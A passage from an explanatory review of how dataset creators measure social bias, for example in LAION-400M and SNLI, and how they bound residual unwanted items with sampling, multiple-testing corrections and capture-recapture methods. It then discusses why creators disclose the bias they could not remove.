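The classifiers scored 97.2% for gender and 87.4% for race on pictures held back from training. These scores overstate their accuracy, because the test pictures, like the training pictures, were mostly ones on which three models had already agreed. Two annotators also labelled 648 images, and their agreement on race had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.654. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well, at 0.638. The annotators often disagreed about whether a face looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether it looked East Asian or Southeast Asian.

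This limits any audit of this kind. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because people disagree on the labels it should learn, and the person in the picture might give yet another. The effect on the results depends on the type of error. Random mistakes mix the groups together and make real links look weaker, while mistakes that depend on the scene can create false ones. The researchers noticed that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If the race classifier also relied on cues such as a desert or a headscarf, it could label too many people in war photographs as Middle Eastern and so exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and violence.

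Girrbach and colleagues then retrieved every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the collection. They left out people whose group was mixed or unclear.

| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
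| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The figures for large and small groups are not directly comparable. Men make up roughly 55% of the people labelled male or female, and a group with that share of the pictures can rise by at most 82%, at which point it has all of them. Against that maximum, +57% is a very strong link. A small group can triple its share and still appear in a minority of the crime-word images.

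The percentages also depend on a crude word list, which contains "thug" and "terrorist" but also "battery", "hacker", "prosecution" and "acquittal". A caption with "assault" may describe a victim, and one with "arrest" may show the police officer. The audit therefore establishes that some groups appear unusually often near crime-related words, but not that the captions call them criminals. A model that learns from co-occurrence may still associate those groups with criminality.

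The researchers also scored the captions with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of a text mainly from its words. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. People perceived as Middle Eastern had the highest share of any racial group, at 40%. Trained sentiment classifiers showed the same pattern. A negative caption is not necessarily hostile, since a sympathetic report on a bombing also gets a negative score.

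Finally, they combined gender with race into 14 groups and used PMI to find the topics most strongly linked to each. "Firearms/weapons" and "military" were among the top topics for Middle Eastern men, "poverty/hunger" for Black women, and "pregnancy" and "flowers" for White women. For this step they used a language model's descriptions of each person, so some of the links may come from that model and not from LAION-400M.

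### Stereotypes that workers wrote into SNLI

Associations can also enter a dataset after its creators have collected the source material. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a benchmark of 570,000 sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators showed online workers a photograph's caption without the photograph and asked them to write new captions that were definitely true, might be true, or were definitely false. Workers had to fill in the missing details from their own ideas of what the people described would do.

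Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words in the original captions and words in the workers' sentences. Workers wrote "gossip" and "husbands" disproportionately often when a caption mentioned "women", and "hairdresser" when it mentioned "woman". When a caption mentioned "men", "engineers" was disproportionately common in the sentences that might be true. Stereotypes seemed strongest in that category, perhaps because it left workers the most freedom.

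Some of the words most strongly linked to "women" and "girl" in the lists were misspellings such as "wemon" and "gril". For many racial terms, the top words were other racial terms, because workers had found that swapping one for another was a quick way to write a false caption. The lists needed careful reading because a count alone would not distinguish this shortcut from prejudice.

Rudinger and colleagues found weaker patterns for race and religion than for gender, but warned that this might only reflect a shortage of examples. Individual items support the warning. One worker, given a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, wrote "The Muslims are terrorists." Item-by-item screening would catch that sentence, but word counts might miss the bias when a group is rarely mentioned.

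Many creators now use language models to write such sentences. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions the SNLI workers had received and rebuilt part of the corpus with each. The models produced much the same gender stereotypes. In GPT-4's version, "woman" was associated with "oven" and "baking", and "man" with "mowing" and "suit". Racial associations were again unclear, this time because race came up far less often in the models' sentences than in the workers'.

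Those three models are old, but newer ones also make such associations. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded what else the model filled in. All 23 models produced links that human raters considered harmful. Twelve models, for example, linked Jewish characters with finance. Creators who generate their items therefore have to count associations as carefully as those who collect them.

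### Cues that stand in for a group

When a count shows a link between a group and an attribute, creators can remove the group from the data by deleting the words that name it or covering the people in the pictures. This is less effective than it seems, because other features of the items often correlate with the group, and a model can use them as a proxy, or stand-in, for it.

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured the extent of this in COCO and OpenImages, two widely used image datasets. They trained classifiers to tell pictures of people labelled female from pictures of people labelled male, and hid more and more of each picture. The table gives the chance that a classifier rates a random "female" picture as more likely to be female than a random "male" one. Guessing would score 50%.

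| What the classifier could use | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| The picture with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| The size, shape and position of the rectangle | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| The picture's average colour, as three numbers | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The figures near 58% are weak signals, but it is surprising that average colour is predictive at all. Meister and colleagues suggest the reason is that many of the men are on grassy sports fields and many of the women are in close-up. The most predictive objects in COCO included skateboards and ties for men, and handbags and hair dryers for women. Removing these few would not have helped much, since a classifier given only ten randomly chosen object types out of 80 still reached 58%.

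They also examined a method that automatically erases the parts of a picture that reveal gender. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8% belonged to the background, which anyone training a model to recognise objects needs.

Balancing the number of men and women does not remove the cues either. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) sampled equal numbers of each from four gender-bias benchmarks. A classifier given only the objects still guessed the gender label correctly in 71% to 81% of cases. The objects also affect the bias scores. When the researchers blacked out a random tenth of them, the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, changed by a fifth on average. Some of the measured reaction to women is therefore probably a reaction to objects such as handbags. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without such cues, and recommend publishing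 bias scores together with a measure of how much they shift under small changes like this.

Proxies also make counts harder to interpret. In *StereoTales*, stories in English attached harmful attributes to Christian characters. The researchers suspect that the models associated these characters with working-class Latin American immigrants, and that the stereotype was about immigrants rather than Christians. A table of two attributes cannot show which of several overlapping attributes accounts for the association, so a creator who "corrects" the wrong one may leave the stereotype in place.

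Conversely, a link can exist only for a combination. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 captions for each of four groups, and 40 captions in total contain a crime word.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Group B | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Group A and men each appear with crime words exactly as often as expected by chance, so both PMIs are zero. But men of group A appear with crime words 50% more often than expected, and nobody will notice unless they count that combination separately.

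### Why the search cannot be exhaustive

An audit cannot count groups that it does not label. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues' classifier marked more than half of the people as "unclear" for race. The audit also has no category for non-binary people, because pictures rarely show reliably that someone is non-binary and the available models hardly ever use the label. The researchers acknowledge that this omission contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets.

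There is also no agreed list of groups to check. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) deliberately omit one from *SoUnD Framework*, their guide to analysing how datasets represent people. Social categories differ between countries and change over time. A list of disability terms from 30 years ago, for example, would miss much of today's vocabulary. One sign can also point to several groups, as with Spanish surnames, which are common in both Latin America and the Philippines.

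Even with perfect labels, many pairings of a group with an attribute are too rare to measure. If a group appears in 50 of 10,000 captions and an attribute in another 50, chance alone would put them together in an average of 0.25 captions. A link four times as strong would produce an average of one, which could also be a coincidence. This kind of audit therefore protects the smallest minorities least, although they may be the people a stereotype hurts most.

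The number of combinations is also a problem. A list of 200 group terms and 1,000 attributes gives 200,000 pairs. Pairing the group terms with each other, to find links like the one for men of group A, adds 19,900 combined groups and nearly 20 million more tests. Díaz and colleagues say that running every analysis would produce an unmanageable number of results, and they expect most people to start from biases that earlier research has documented. Starting there is sensible, but it favours well-studied stereotypes over those that nobody has thought of yet.

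### Correcting for many tests

A test at the 5% level flags a pair if chance alone would produce a surplus that large less than 5% of the time. With 200,000 pairs, such a test would flag about 10,000 even if no group were linked to any attribute. Creators who publish or act on the raw list will mostly be dealing with surpluses produced by chance.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a pair needs a probability below 0.00000025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%. Rudinger and colleagues used Holm's version, which applies the same threshold to the strongest pair and a slightly looser one to each pair after it.

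The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the more modest aim of keeping false alarms to about 5% of the pairs it flags. It sorts the pairs from least to most probable under chance, then flags every pair up to and including the last one whose probability is below 5% × (its rank ÷ the number of tests). The 5% limit is guaranteed if the tests are independent or related in certain ways, but counts from one dataset overlap heavily, because a caption that contributes to one pair usually contributes to others. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version remains valid however the tests are related, but its cutoff is about 13 times stricter for 200,000 tests.

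The caption example shows the drawback of these corrections. Suppose the crime-word pair is one of 200,000 pairs, and each Benjamini procedure flags 1,000 of them. The last column assumes that the link is real and group A truly has twice its normal share of crime-word captions.

| Method | Captions (of 100) needed to flag group A | Chance of missing a true doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28 | under 1% |
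| Benjamini–Hochberg | 36 | 18% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 39 | 38% |
| Bonferroni | 43 | 70% |

The observed count of 40 would be significant under both Benjamini procedures but not under Bonferroni. When a search is meant to find candidates for human inspection, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice, because a reviewer can check 50 false alarms among 1,000 flagged pairs in an afternoon, while a missed link stays in the dataset. Bonferroni makes more sense for someone who intends to claim that a named dataset has a particular bias.

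Testing fewer pairs helps more than using a more sophisticated correction. With 20 groups and 10 attributes, creators run only 200 tests, and the Bonferroni cutoff falls to 36 captions. They must choose the pairs before looking at the counts, because picking the 200 most suspicious pairs afterwards would bring back all the false alarms.

In very large datasets, such as one with 200 million people, differences too small to matter will remain statistically significant after any correction, so the size of an association is a more useful guide than its significance. *StereoTales* kept a pair only if it passed the Benjamini–Yekutieli test and was at least twice as frequent as expected. The twofold threshold is arbitrary, and it would exclude most of the associations in the LAION-400M table, including the one for people perceived as Black.

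### Which associations to change

Most associations that pass these tests are harmless. Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 and asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4. About 15% of the associations the models produced were harmful. The rest included older characters being retired.

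The ratings depend on who gives them. About 90% of these raters were White, and the researchers treat their figure as a minimum because people in Britain may not recognise a stereotype familiar in India or Brazil. They also had the 23 language models rate the same links. The models' ratings correlated moderately with the human ones (0.62) but underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration, so a creator who leaves the sorting to a model will tend to overlook these stereotypes.

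There are good reasons to leave some unwelcome associations in a dataset. Meister and colleagues point out that differences between groups can reflect historically important distinctions, and that removing every gender cue would remove much of a picture's useful content. Deleting items can also make a poorly represented group even rarer. Díaz and colleagues found that in C4, a dataset of filtered web text, words for old age were associated with "dementia" and "degeneration", but deleting those pages would leave even less text about older people. They estimate that removing sexual content from LAION-400M could eliminate nearly half of the mentions of some queer identities. A perfectly balanced dataset also no longer resembles the world. WinoBias gives every occupation the same frequency, which suits its purpose, but Zhang and colleagues caution against generalising from it to occupations in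 ordinary text.

The case for intervening is stronger for benchmarks than for most other data. Researchers use a benchmark repeatedly to measure quality, and Díaz and colleagues argue that this can justify repairs that would be too expensive elsewhere. Realism is also a weaker reason to leave associations in place than it seems, because a benchmark's creators have usually selected their items heavily already. A caption benchmark gains little from reproducing the proportions in which newspapers print arrest photographs. Creators should change a link that demeans a group if the task does not depend on it, and keep one that the task does depend on, such as the link between sex and symptoms in medical questions. For the many cases in between, they will have to ask people from the group concerned.

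How they change it matters too. In the caption example, there are at least three ways to remove group A's surplus:

| Change | Captions affected | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete crime-word captions of group A | 25 | Loses accurate items |
| Add crime-word captions of other people | 100 | Doubles the amount of crime in the dataset |
| Add captions of group A without crime words | 3,333 | Raises group A from 20% to 40% of the dataset |

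Deletion takes by far the least work, and losing 25 captions out of 10,000 is trivial. The loss may not be trivial when the group is small or the attribute is common, and adding items then becomes worth the effort. Whichever method they choose, the creators need to repeat the whole count afterwards. If the 3,333 new captions all describe people at weddings, for example, adding them will replace one association with another.

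## Estimating how much remains

After screening a dataset, many creators state that some bias may remain. This is true of nearly every dataset, so prospective users learn very little from it. With about a day of reading, creators could instead estimate how many unwanted items remain.

### A random sample of the remaining items

Suppose 500,000 items have passed the filters. The creators pick 3,000 of them at random, check each one against their written rule and find none that breaks it. They can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the dataset, or 500 items, breaks the rule.

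To get this figure, they ask how bad the dataset could be and still produce a clean sample. If a share p of the items is unwanted, one random item is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the p at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The sample makes more than 500 unwanted items implausible, but the true number may be 50 or zero.

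If the creators find a few unwanted items, they replace the 3 with a larger number. The standard method (the Clopper–Pearson bound) is to raise p until the chance of finding that many or fewer falls to 5%.

| Unwanted items found in 3,000 | Number replacing the 3 | Best estimate for 500,000 items | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 167 | 790 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 333 | 1,050 |
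| 5 | 10.5 | 833 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1,667 | 2,830 |

The sample has to come from the items the filter kept. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking only flagged items, however many, gives no useful bound on what the filter missed, because the results would look the same even if every unflagged item were unwanted. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) draws a related distinction for audits of online platforms between samples taken before moderation, which show what people upload, and samples taken afterwards, which show what users will still see.

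The filter also has to be final before anyone reads the sample. If the creators find three bad items, adjust the filter to catch them and then report the sample as clean, the bound is invalid and they need a fresh sample. The sample must also be random. Aubin and colleagues found nothing, but they looked only at the nearest neighbours of known unsafe images, so their result doesn't give a bound.

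Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid method of ruling out m missed items among N needs a number of checks roughly proportional to N/m. To lower the bound from 500 missed items to 50, the creators would have to read about 30,000 items.

### What published checks imply

Many dataset papers describe a check like this without estimating how many bad entries could remain. In *mOSCAR* (2024), a collection of 1.15 billion web images with text in 163 languages, the creators inspected 1,000 images that had passed their filters and found no sexual or similar content. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the images, or about 3.4 million, could still be unsafe. For *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025), two researchers checked 69 of 1,083,073 warnings from code-checking programs, and all 69 passed. That result is compatible with about 46,000 bad entries.

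Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) reviewed 50,000 of the 12 million Reddit images in *RedCaps* after filtering. They found one unsafe image and 79 with faces, which they had also tried to remove. From this they estimated that about 240 unsafe images and 19,000 images with faces remained, but they gave no confidence interval. The 95% upper bounds would be about 1,140 and 23,000. The bound for unsafe images is nearly five times the estimate, while the bound for faces is only about a fifth higher, because a count of 1 has much greater relative uncertainty than a count of 79.

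*EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark built from first-person video, does report intervals. Of 756 sampled items, 32 failed at least one quality criterion, a rate of 4.2% with an interval from 3.0% to 5.9%. All 756 passed one of the criteria, but the interval still allowed for a failure rate of up to 0.5%. These failures were faults in how the items describe the video rather than offensive content, but the same calculation applies to both.

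A common mistake is to use the margin of error for opinion polls, which is widest for shares near one half. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, reports a margin of 2.2 percentage points for a human check of 2,000 translated items, and concludes that the check would almost certainly have revealed an error affecting more than about 2% of the benchmark. The check was more sensitive than the paper claimed, because an error affecting only 0.15% of items has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 2,000.

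All these formulas assume that the creators draw items one by one. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) instead checked 100 whole sets of generated images, each set showing one scene with people of different races and genders, and found that 97.5% of the images matched their captions. Images in the same set probably succeed or fail together, so an interval that treated each image as a separate draw would be too narrow.

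### Reviewers who miss things

The bound of 500 assumes that the reviewers recognise every unwanted item they read. If they catch only 70%, the clean sample limits only the number of items they would have noticed, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the bound by the catch rate, which gives 500 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 714 items.

The creators can measure the catch rate by planting known unwanted items in the review queue. But if reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted items, their true rate could be as low as about 62%, which raises the bound to roughly 800. Each of the two figures has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%. The planted items should be as subtle as the ones that slip past a filter, or the measured rate will be too high.

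Real catch rates can be far below 70%. *SALUS* (2026) re-examined 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. After its own manual review, the BIRD team had changed 21 of those 68 tasks and left 47 unchanged. If all 68 are wrong, the team's review fixed fewer than a third. Two auditors may also disagree about the same items. For *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark on recognising safety hazards, one auditor found wrong labels in 1.10% of a sample and the other in 4.26%.

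Those were mostly factual errors, and offensiveness is harder to judge. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question after they corrected plain mistakes and counted compatible answers as matching. Most remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment.

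*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts and highlighted the words behind their decision. Annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive mostly highlighted overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. They had read the post carefully but differed on what counts as hateful.

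The choice of reviewer also matters. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators from the group a text targets with annotators from outside it. Outsiders more often missed harm in text about Asian people, but they rated text about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. One of the two annotators for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) did not know some of the more obscure slurs and harmful phrases.

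The 70% correction therefore works for slurs and other clear violations but less well for borderline items, because there is no agreed answer on whether they are violations. Publishing two bounds for these items seems more honest, with an upper bound that counts every item any reviewer objected to and a lower bound that counts only those most reviewers objected to.

### Sampling by stratum

Items that mention people probably contain most of the harm, but if they make up 100,000 of the 500,000 items, a simple random sample of 3,000 will include only about 600 of them. The creators can instead divide the dataset into parts, called strata, and read more items from the part that worries them. Suppose they read 2,000 items that mention people and 1,000 that do not.

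| Stratum | Items | Read | Unwanted | Estimated remaining | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions people | 100,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 250 | 580 |
| Does not | 400,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,470 |
| Whole dataset | 500,000 | 3,000 | 5 | 250 | 2,050 |

To weight the result, they multiply the rate found in each stratum by the number of items in it, then add the products. Without weights, finding 5 in 3,000 would give an estimate of 833 unwanted items, more than three times the weighted estimate. Weighting made a similar difference in *TSHA*, where it lowered the first auditor's error rate from 1.10% to 0.41%.

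For the overall bound, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate each stratum's bound at a stricter level, here 97.5%, so that both hold together with 95% confidence, then add the two bounds. The total, 2,050, is disappointingly high. Most of it comes from the 400,000 items that mention nobody, because the creators read only 1,000 of them, though they found nothing unwanted there. A simple random sample of the same total size would probably have contained one or two unwanted items and given a bound of 790 to 1,050. Oversampling gives a tighter bound for the items about people but a looser one for the whole dataset, so creators need to decide beforehand which they want to publish.

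Strata can also come from a classifier's scores. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled 805 of 124,757 conversations as toxic. A second program picked out 1,874 whose labels looked doubtful, and human readers found that the model had missed 155 toxic conversations among them and wrongly flagged 14. Doubtful items are worth reading, but reading them gives no bound on the errors in the other 122,883. If the creators also read a random sample of those, they could bound the errors in the whole collection. An inaccurate classifier would make this design less efficient but would not bias the weighted estimate.

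### Two independent searches

Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one search of the unscreened dataset finds 400 unwanted items, another finds 300, and 240 are in both. The second search found 240 of the first one's 400, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the unwanted items, its 300 finds imply a total of 500:

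total ≈ 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500

Together the searches found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different items, so about 40 remain in the dataset after the creators delete everything found.

This estimate is far below the sample's bound of 500, but it assumes that the two searches miss items independently, which filters rarely do. Suppose the dataset also contains 200 hostile items that use no offensive word and that neither filter catches. The counts stay at 400, 300 and 240, and the formula still gives a total of 500, but 240 items remain instead of 40. Shared blind spots always make the estimate too low. Searches that specialise in different items, such as one for slurs and one for coded insults, overlap less than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too high.

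Creators should therefore pair methods that work as differently as possible, such as a word list and a human reader. Even then, they should treat the figure of 40 as a rough guide. The random sample of 3,000 cannot confirm it, because a sample that size would contain only 0.24 of those 40 items on average.

### Why flags are not findings

The formula needs counts of confirmed items, not all flagged items. If the first filter had flagged 1,000 items to find its 400, the second had flagged 900 to find its 300, and 300 flags overlapped, using the flags would give 1,000 × 900 ÷ 300 = 3,000 unwanted items. That is six times too many, because the filters mostly raise different false alarms, which add much more to each filter's count than to the overlap.

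In two published checks, most flagged items were false alarms, so the number of flags greatly overstated the number of real problems. Desai and colleagues removed 87,000 images that a detector had flagged as pornographic, but only 65 of the 5,000 they checked were unsafe, so probably only around 1,100 of the removed images were. The *mOSCAR* team scanned its text for leaked API keys (the passwords programs use to access online services) and got about 200,000 matches, but in a sample of 1,000, only two might have been real.

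Flags can also be wrong about individual items while the total looks right. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared six language models with human annotators, who had found defects in 68% of 322 documents. Three models came close to that rate but flagged different documents. The researchers kept the human labels.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) shows a sound way to estimate what screening leaves behind. It audits DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images whose creators ran a face detector so that the download program could blur people's faces. The researchers ran a second detector on 100,000 random images, and it reported faces in 1,445 where the first had found none. They looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in only 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. From the confirmed images they estimated, with 95% confidence, that between 100 and 119 million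 images in the full collection contain faces the first detector missed. Using all 1,445 would have given an estimate of about 185 million. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed. There may be many of these, since most of the missed faces they confirmed were very small.

If there are too many flags to check, creators can check a random sample and scale the total to match. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a survey of research using decision-tree models, checked a random sample of 1,000 of its 19,405 records and, based on the results, multiplied one of its automated counts by 0.415.

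### Reading everything

At ten seconds per item, one person would need about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks, to read all 500,000 items. The sample of 3,000 would take a little over eight hours.

A full reading would also miss some unwanted items. If 500 remain and the reader catches 70%, 150 are left, and the creators would need a new sample to estimate that number. A second reader would double the hours and leave 45, or more if both readers tend to miss the same items. A reader is also unlikely to be as alert in the thirtieth week as in the first.

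For *XDomainBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning across several fields, six PhD students inspected half of the dataset item by item and found problems in 0.4% of it. The team then used the patterns in those items to screen the other half. This saves a lot of labour but finds only problems that resemble the earlier ones. Measuring the rest would require a random sample of the second half. A full reading of a 5,000-item benchmark takes about 14 hours, so there is little reason to skip it.

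### What to report for associations

None of these bounds covers association-level harm. A dataset could contain no unwanted items and still have a surplus like group A's in the crime-word captions. Creators also cannot draw a random sample of associations to check, because nobody has a complete list of groups and attributes.

Dataset creators can report how thoroughly they searched for bias, including which pairs of groups and attributes they tested. A reader also needs to know the smallest effect the test would probably have detected. The table gives this effect for 100 captions with a crime word, as a ratio to the expected number. A test would detect an effect of that size four times out of five. The second row uses the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.

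| | Group in 20% of captions | Group in 2% of captions |
|---|---|---|
| One pair tested | 1.6 times | 3.9 times |
| 200 pairs tested | 2.0 times | 5.6 times |

If the creators test 200 pairs and find nothing, they have fairly good evidence that the larger group does not appear with crime words at twice the expected rate. For the smaller group, they could easily have missed even a rate four times the expected one. Reporting only that "we found no significant associations" doesn't show readers that the evidence is much weaker for the smaller group.

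The last thing to report is which groups the creators did not cover. Howard and colleagues list the 260 occupations, six races, five physical characteristics and two gender terms in their dataset, and acknowledge that the six races do not represent all races. In *Position*, however, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as diverse or less biased, and found that the creators of 74.8% did not discuss the limitations of their collection methods.

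## Why creators disclose what they could not remove

Creators who know roughly what bias remains in their dataset must decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure may put off reviewers and users, and it can make the dataset look worse than a competing one whose creators said nothing. Creators have several reasons to disclose anyway, some much stronger than others.

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how creators see the matter. It is based on interviews with 30 dataset curators from universities and companies, conducted between November 2023 and March 2024. All 30 had built at least one dataset meant to be fair, so they probably think about bias more than most creators do.

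### What creators can achieve by disclosing

The most common argument for disclosure is that it helps people judge whether a dataset suits their purpose. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed a standard list of questions for creators to answer about their data, names this as one of its aims. Disclosure only helps in this way if it is specific. *Lexical Complexity Prediction and Lexical Simplification for Catalan and Spanish* (Saggion, Bott and colleagues, 2024) presents two datasets for testing programs that replace difficult words with easier ones. Students, acquaintances and paid online workers suggested the replacements, and the researchers checked a sample of 270 suggestions. They report that one person offered "murder" for "femicide", which loses the word's specific meaning, and that two others offered pejorative terms for "lesbian". They explain that a program that produced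 a pejorative term would earn credit for it, because the human suggestions serve as the correct answers.

Someone who builds a reading aid for people with cognitive disabilities can act on this, for instance by checking every suggested replacement for a word that describes people. *DCA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that look for faults in datasets, is even more precise. It reports that 10 of its 221 items involve ethical or legal risks, and that 2 of those 10 may show bias towards particular groups.

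Disclosure also keeps users from treating a claim of screening as a guarantee, even when the creators have not measured what the screening missed. *LAION-5B* (2022) introduced a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. Its creators supply safety tags for distressing content, but warn users not to rely on them to extract a truly safe subset. Without the warning, a company could reasonably have filtered by the tags and done no further checks.

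Creators also hope that outsiders will find and report what they missed. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) argues that without clear documentation or careful auditing, problems can easily go unnoticed long after release and affect later results. But people who find a problem need somewhere to report it. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. They found the owner's contact details on 30 pages and a list of known errors on none. Creators may also be unable to warn users about a newly discovered problem. Curators told Zhao and colleagues that they could not find out who was using their datasets.

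A disclosure can also record a choice between removing harm and keeping groups represented. One curator described quality filters that threw out African American and Hispanic vernacular English because it did not look like perfect English. Another said that making a dataset more diverse in one respect, such as race, tends to make it less diverse in another, such as geography. Creators therefore leave some material in a dataset because removing it would do other damage. If they say so, users with different priorities can make their own choice about what to remove. The maker of a children's app, for example, may want a stricter filter than a linguist who studies dialects.

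Perhaps the best reason for creators to disclose residual bias is that only they can explain why it remains. An outsider can count the slurs in a dataset but cannot tell from the items why its creators kept them. The creators may not remember either. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and report that practitioners often forget important details they did not write down during development, and that reconstructing them later is slow and error-prone.

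Reviewers' expectations are the weakest reason to disclose residual bias. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 dataset papers published from 2021 to 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Only 96 of them (40%) discussed ethics, potential harms or broader impacts, so the other 60% passed review without doing so. The share with a datasheet rose from 48% to 62% and then fell to 53%.

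Reviewers can discourage creators from being frank. According to the interviews, reviewers may ask for figures on annotator agreement and treat low agreement as a sign of poor data, even if the creators wanted a range of views, so creators take a risk when they report that their annotators disagreed about what was offensive.

### How common disclosure is

Few creators of popular benchmarks disclose social bias. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) analysed the papers that introduced 30 benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension. They chose 20 for their citation counts and 10 because developers of leading language models often report results on them. The first author and one of 12 outside annotators coded each paper separately, and their agreement was fairly good (Cohen's kappa 0.78, standard deviation 0.10).

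Three of the 30 papers clearly flagged social bias in their data. Both sets of coders agreed that none mentioned a measure of toxicity. The three cases have little in common:

- **QuAC** tests models on conversational questions about Wikipedia articles. Its creators mention a potential bias towards famous men in a datasheet, along with other biases that they do not specify.
- **GPQA** consists of very difficult science questions written by experts. Its creators state outright that they did not avoid bias. They do not claim that the questions are representative of scientific practice, and they note that the writers tended to call scientists "he".
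- **WinoGrande** tests commonsense reasoning. Its creators trained models on it and ran a separate gender-bias test on those models, which came out relatively well.

Only GPQA's creators describe a specific bias and admit that they did nothing to prevent it. The WinoGrande result is a useful and reassuring measurement of one kind of bias, but it gives little information about what other bias remains.

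The count of three also depends on the definition of bias. The outside annotators counted four papers as informative, including OK-VQA, whose creators had balanced the answers so that models could not score well by always guessing "winter" when asked about the season. Kraft and colleagues did not count this because it has nothing to do with social groups. Two thirds of the papers contained the words "diverse" or "diversity", but only to describe things such as topics or vocabulary, not people's demographics.

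Other studies looked at different material and got very different figures.

| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues | Papers on 30 popular benchmarks | Clear mention of social bias in the data | 10% |
| Rondina and colleagues | Download pages of 100 popular datasets | Any information on offensive content or bias | 3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 238 NeurIPS dataset papers | Any discussion of ethics, harms or impact | 40% |

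The 3% is low partly because Rondina and colleagues looked at download pages, and some creators may have put a disclosure only in their paper. But many people who download a dataset never open the paper. All three pages with a disclosure were on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analyzed the 24,065 datasets hosted on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 31% had a dataset card (a page where creators describe their data) with any text on it, and those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. But in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

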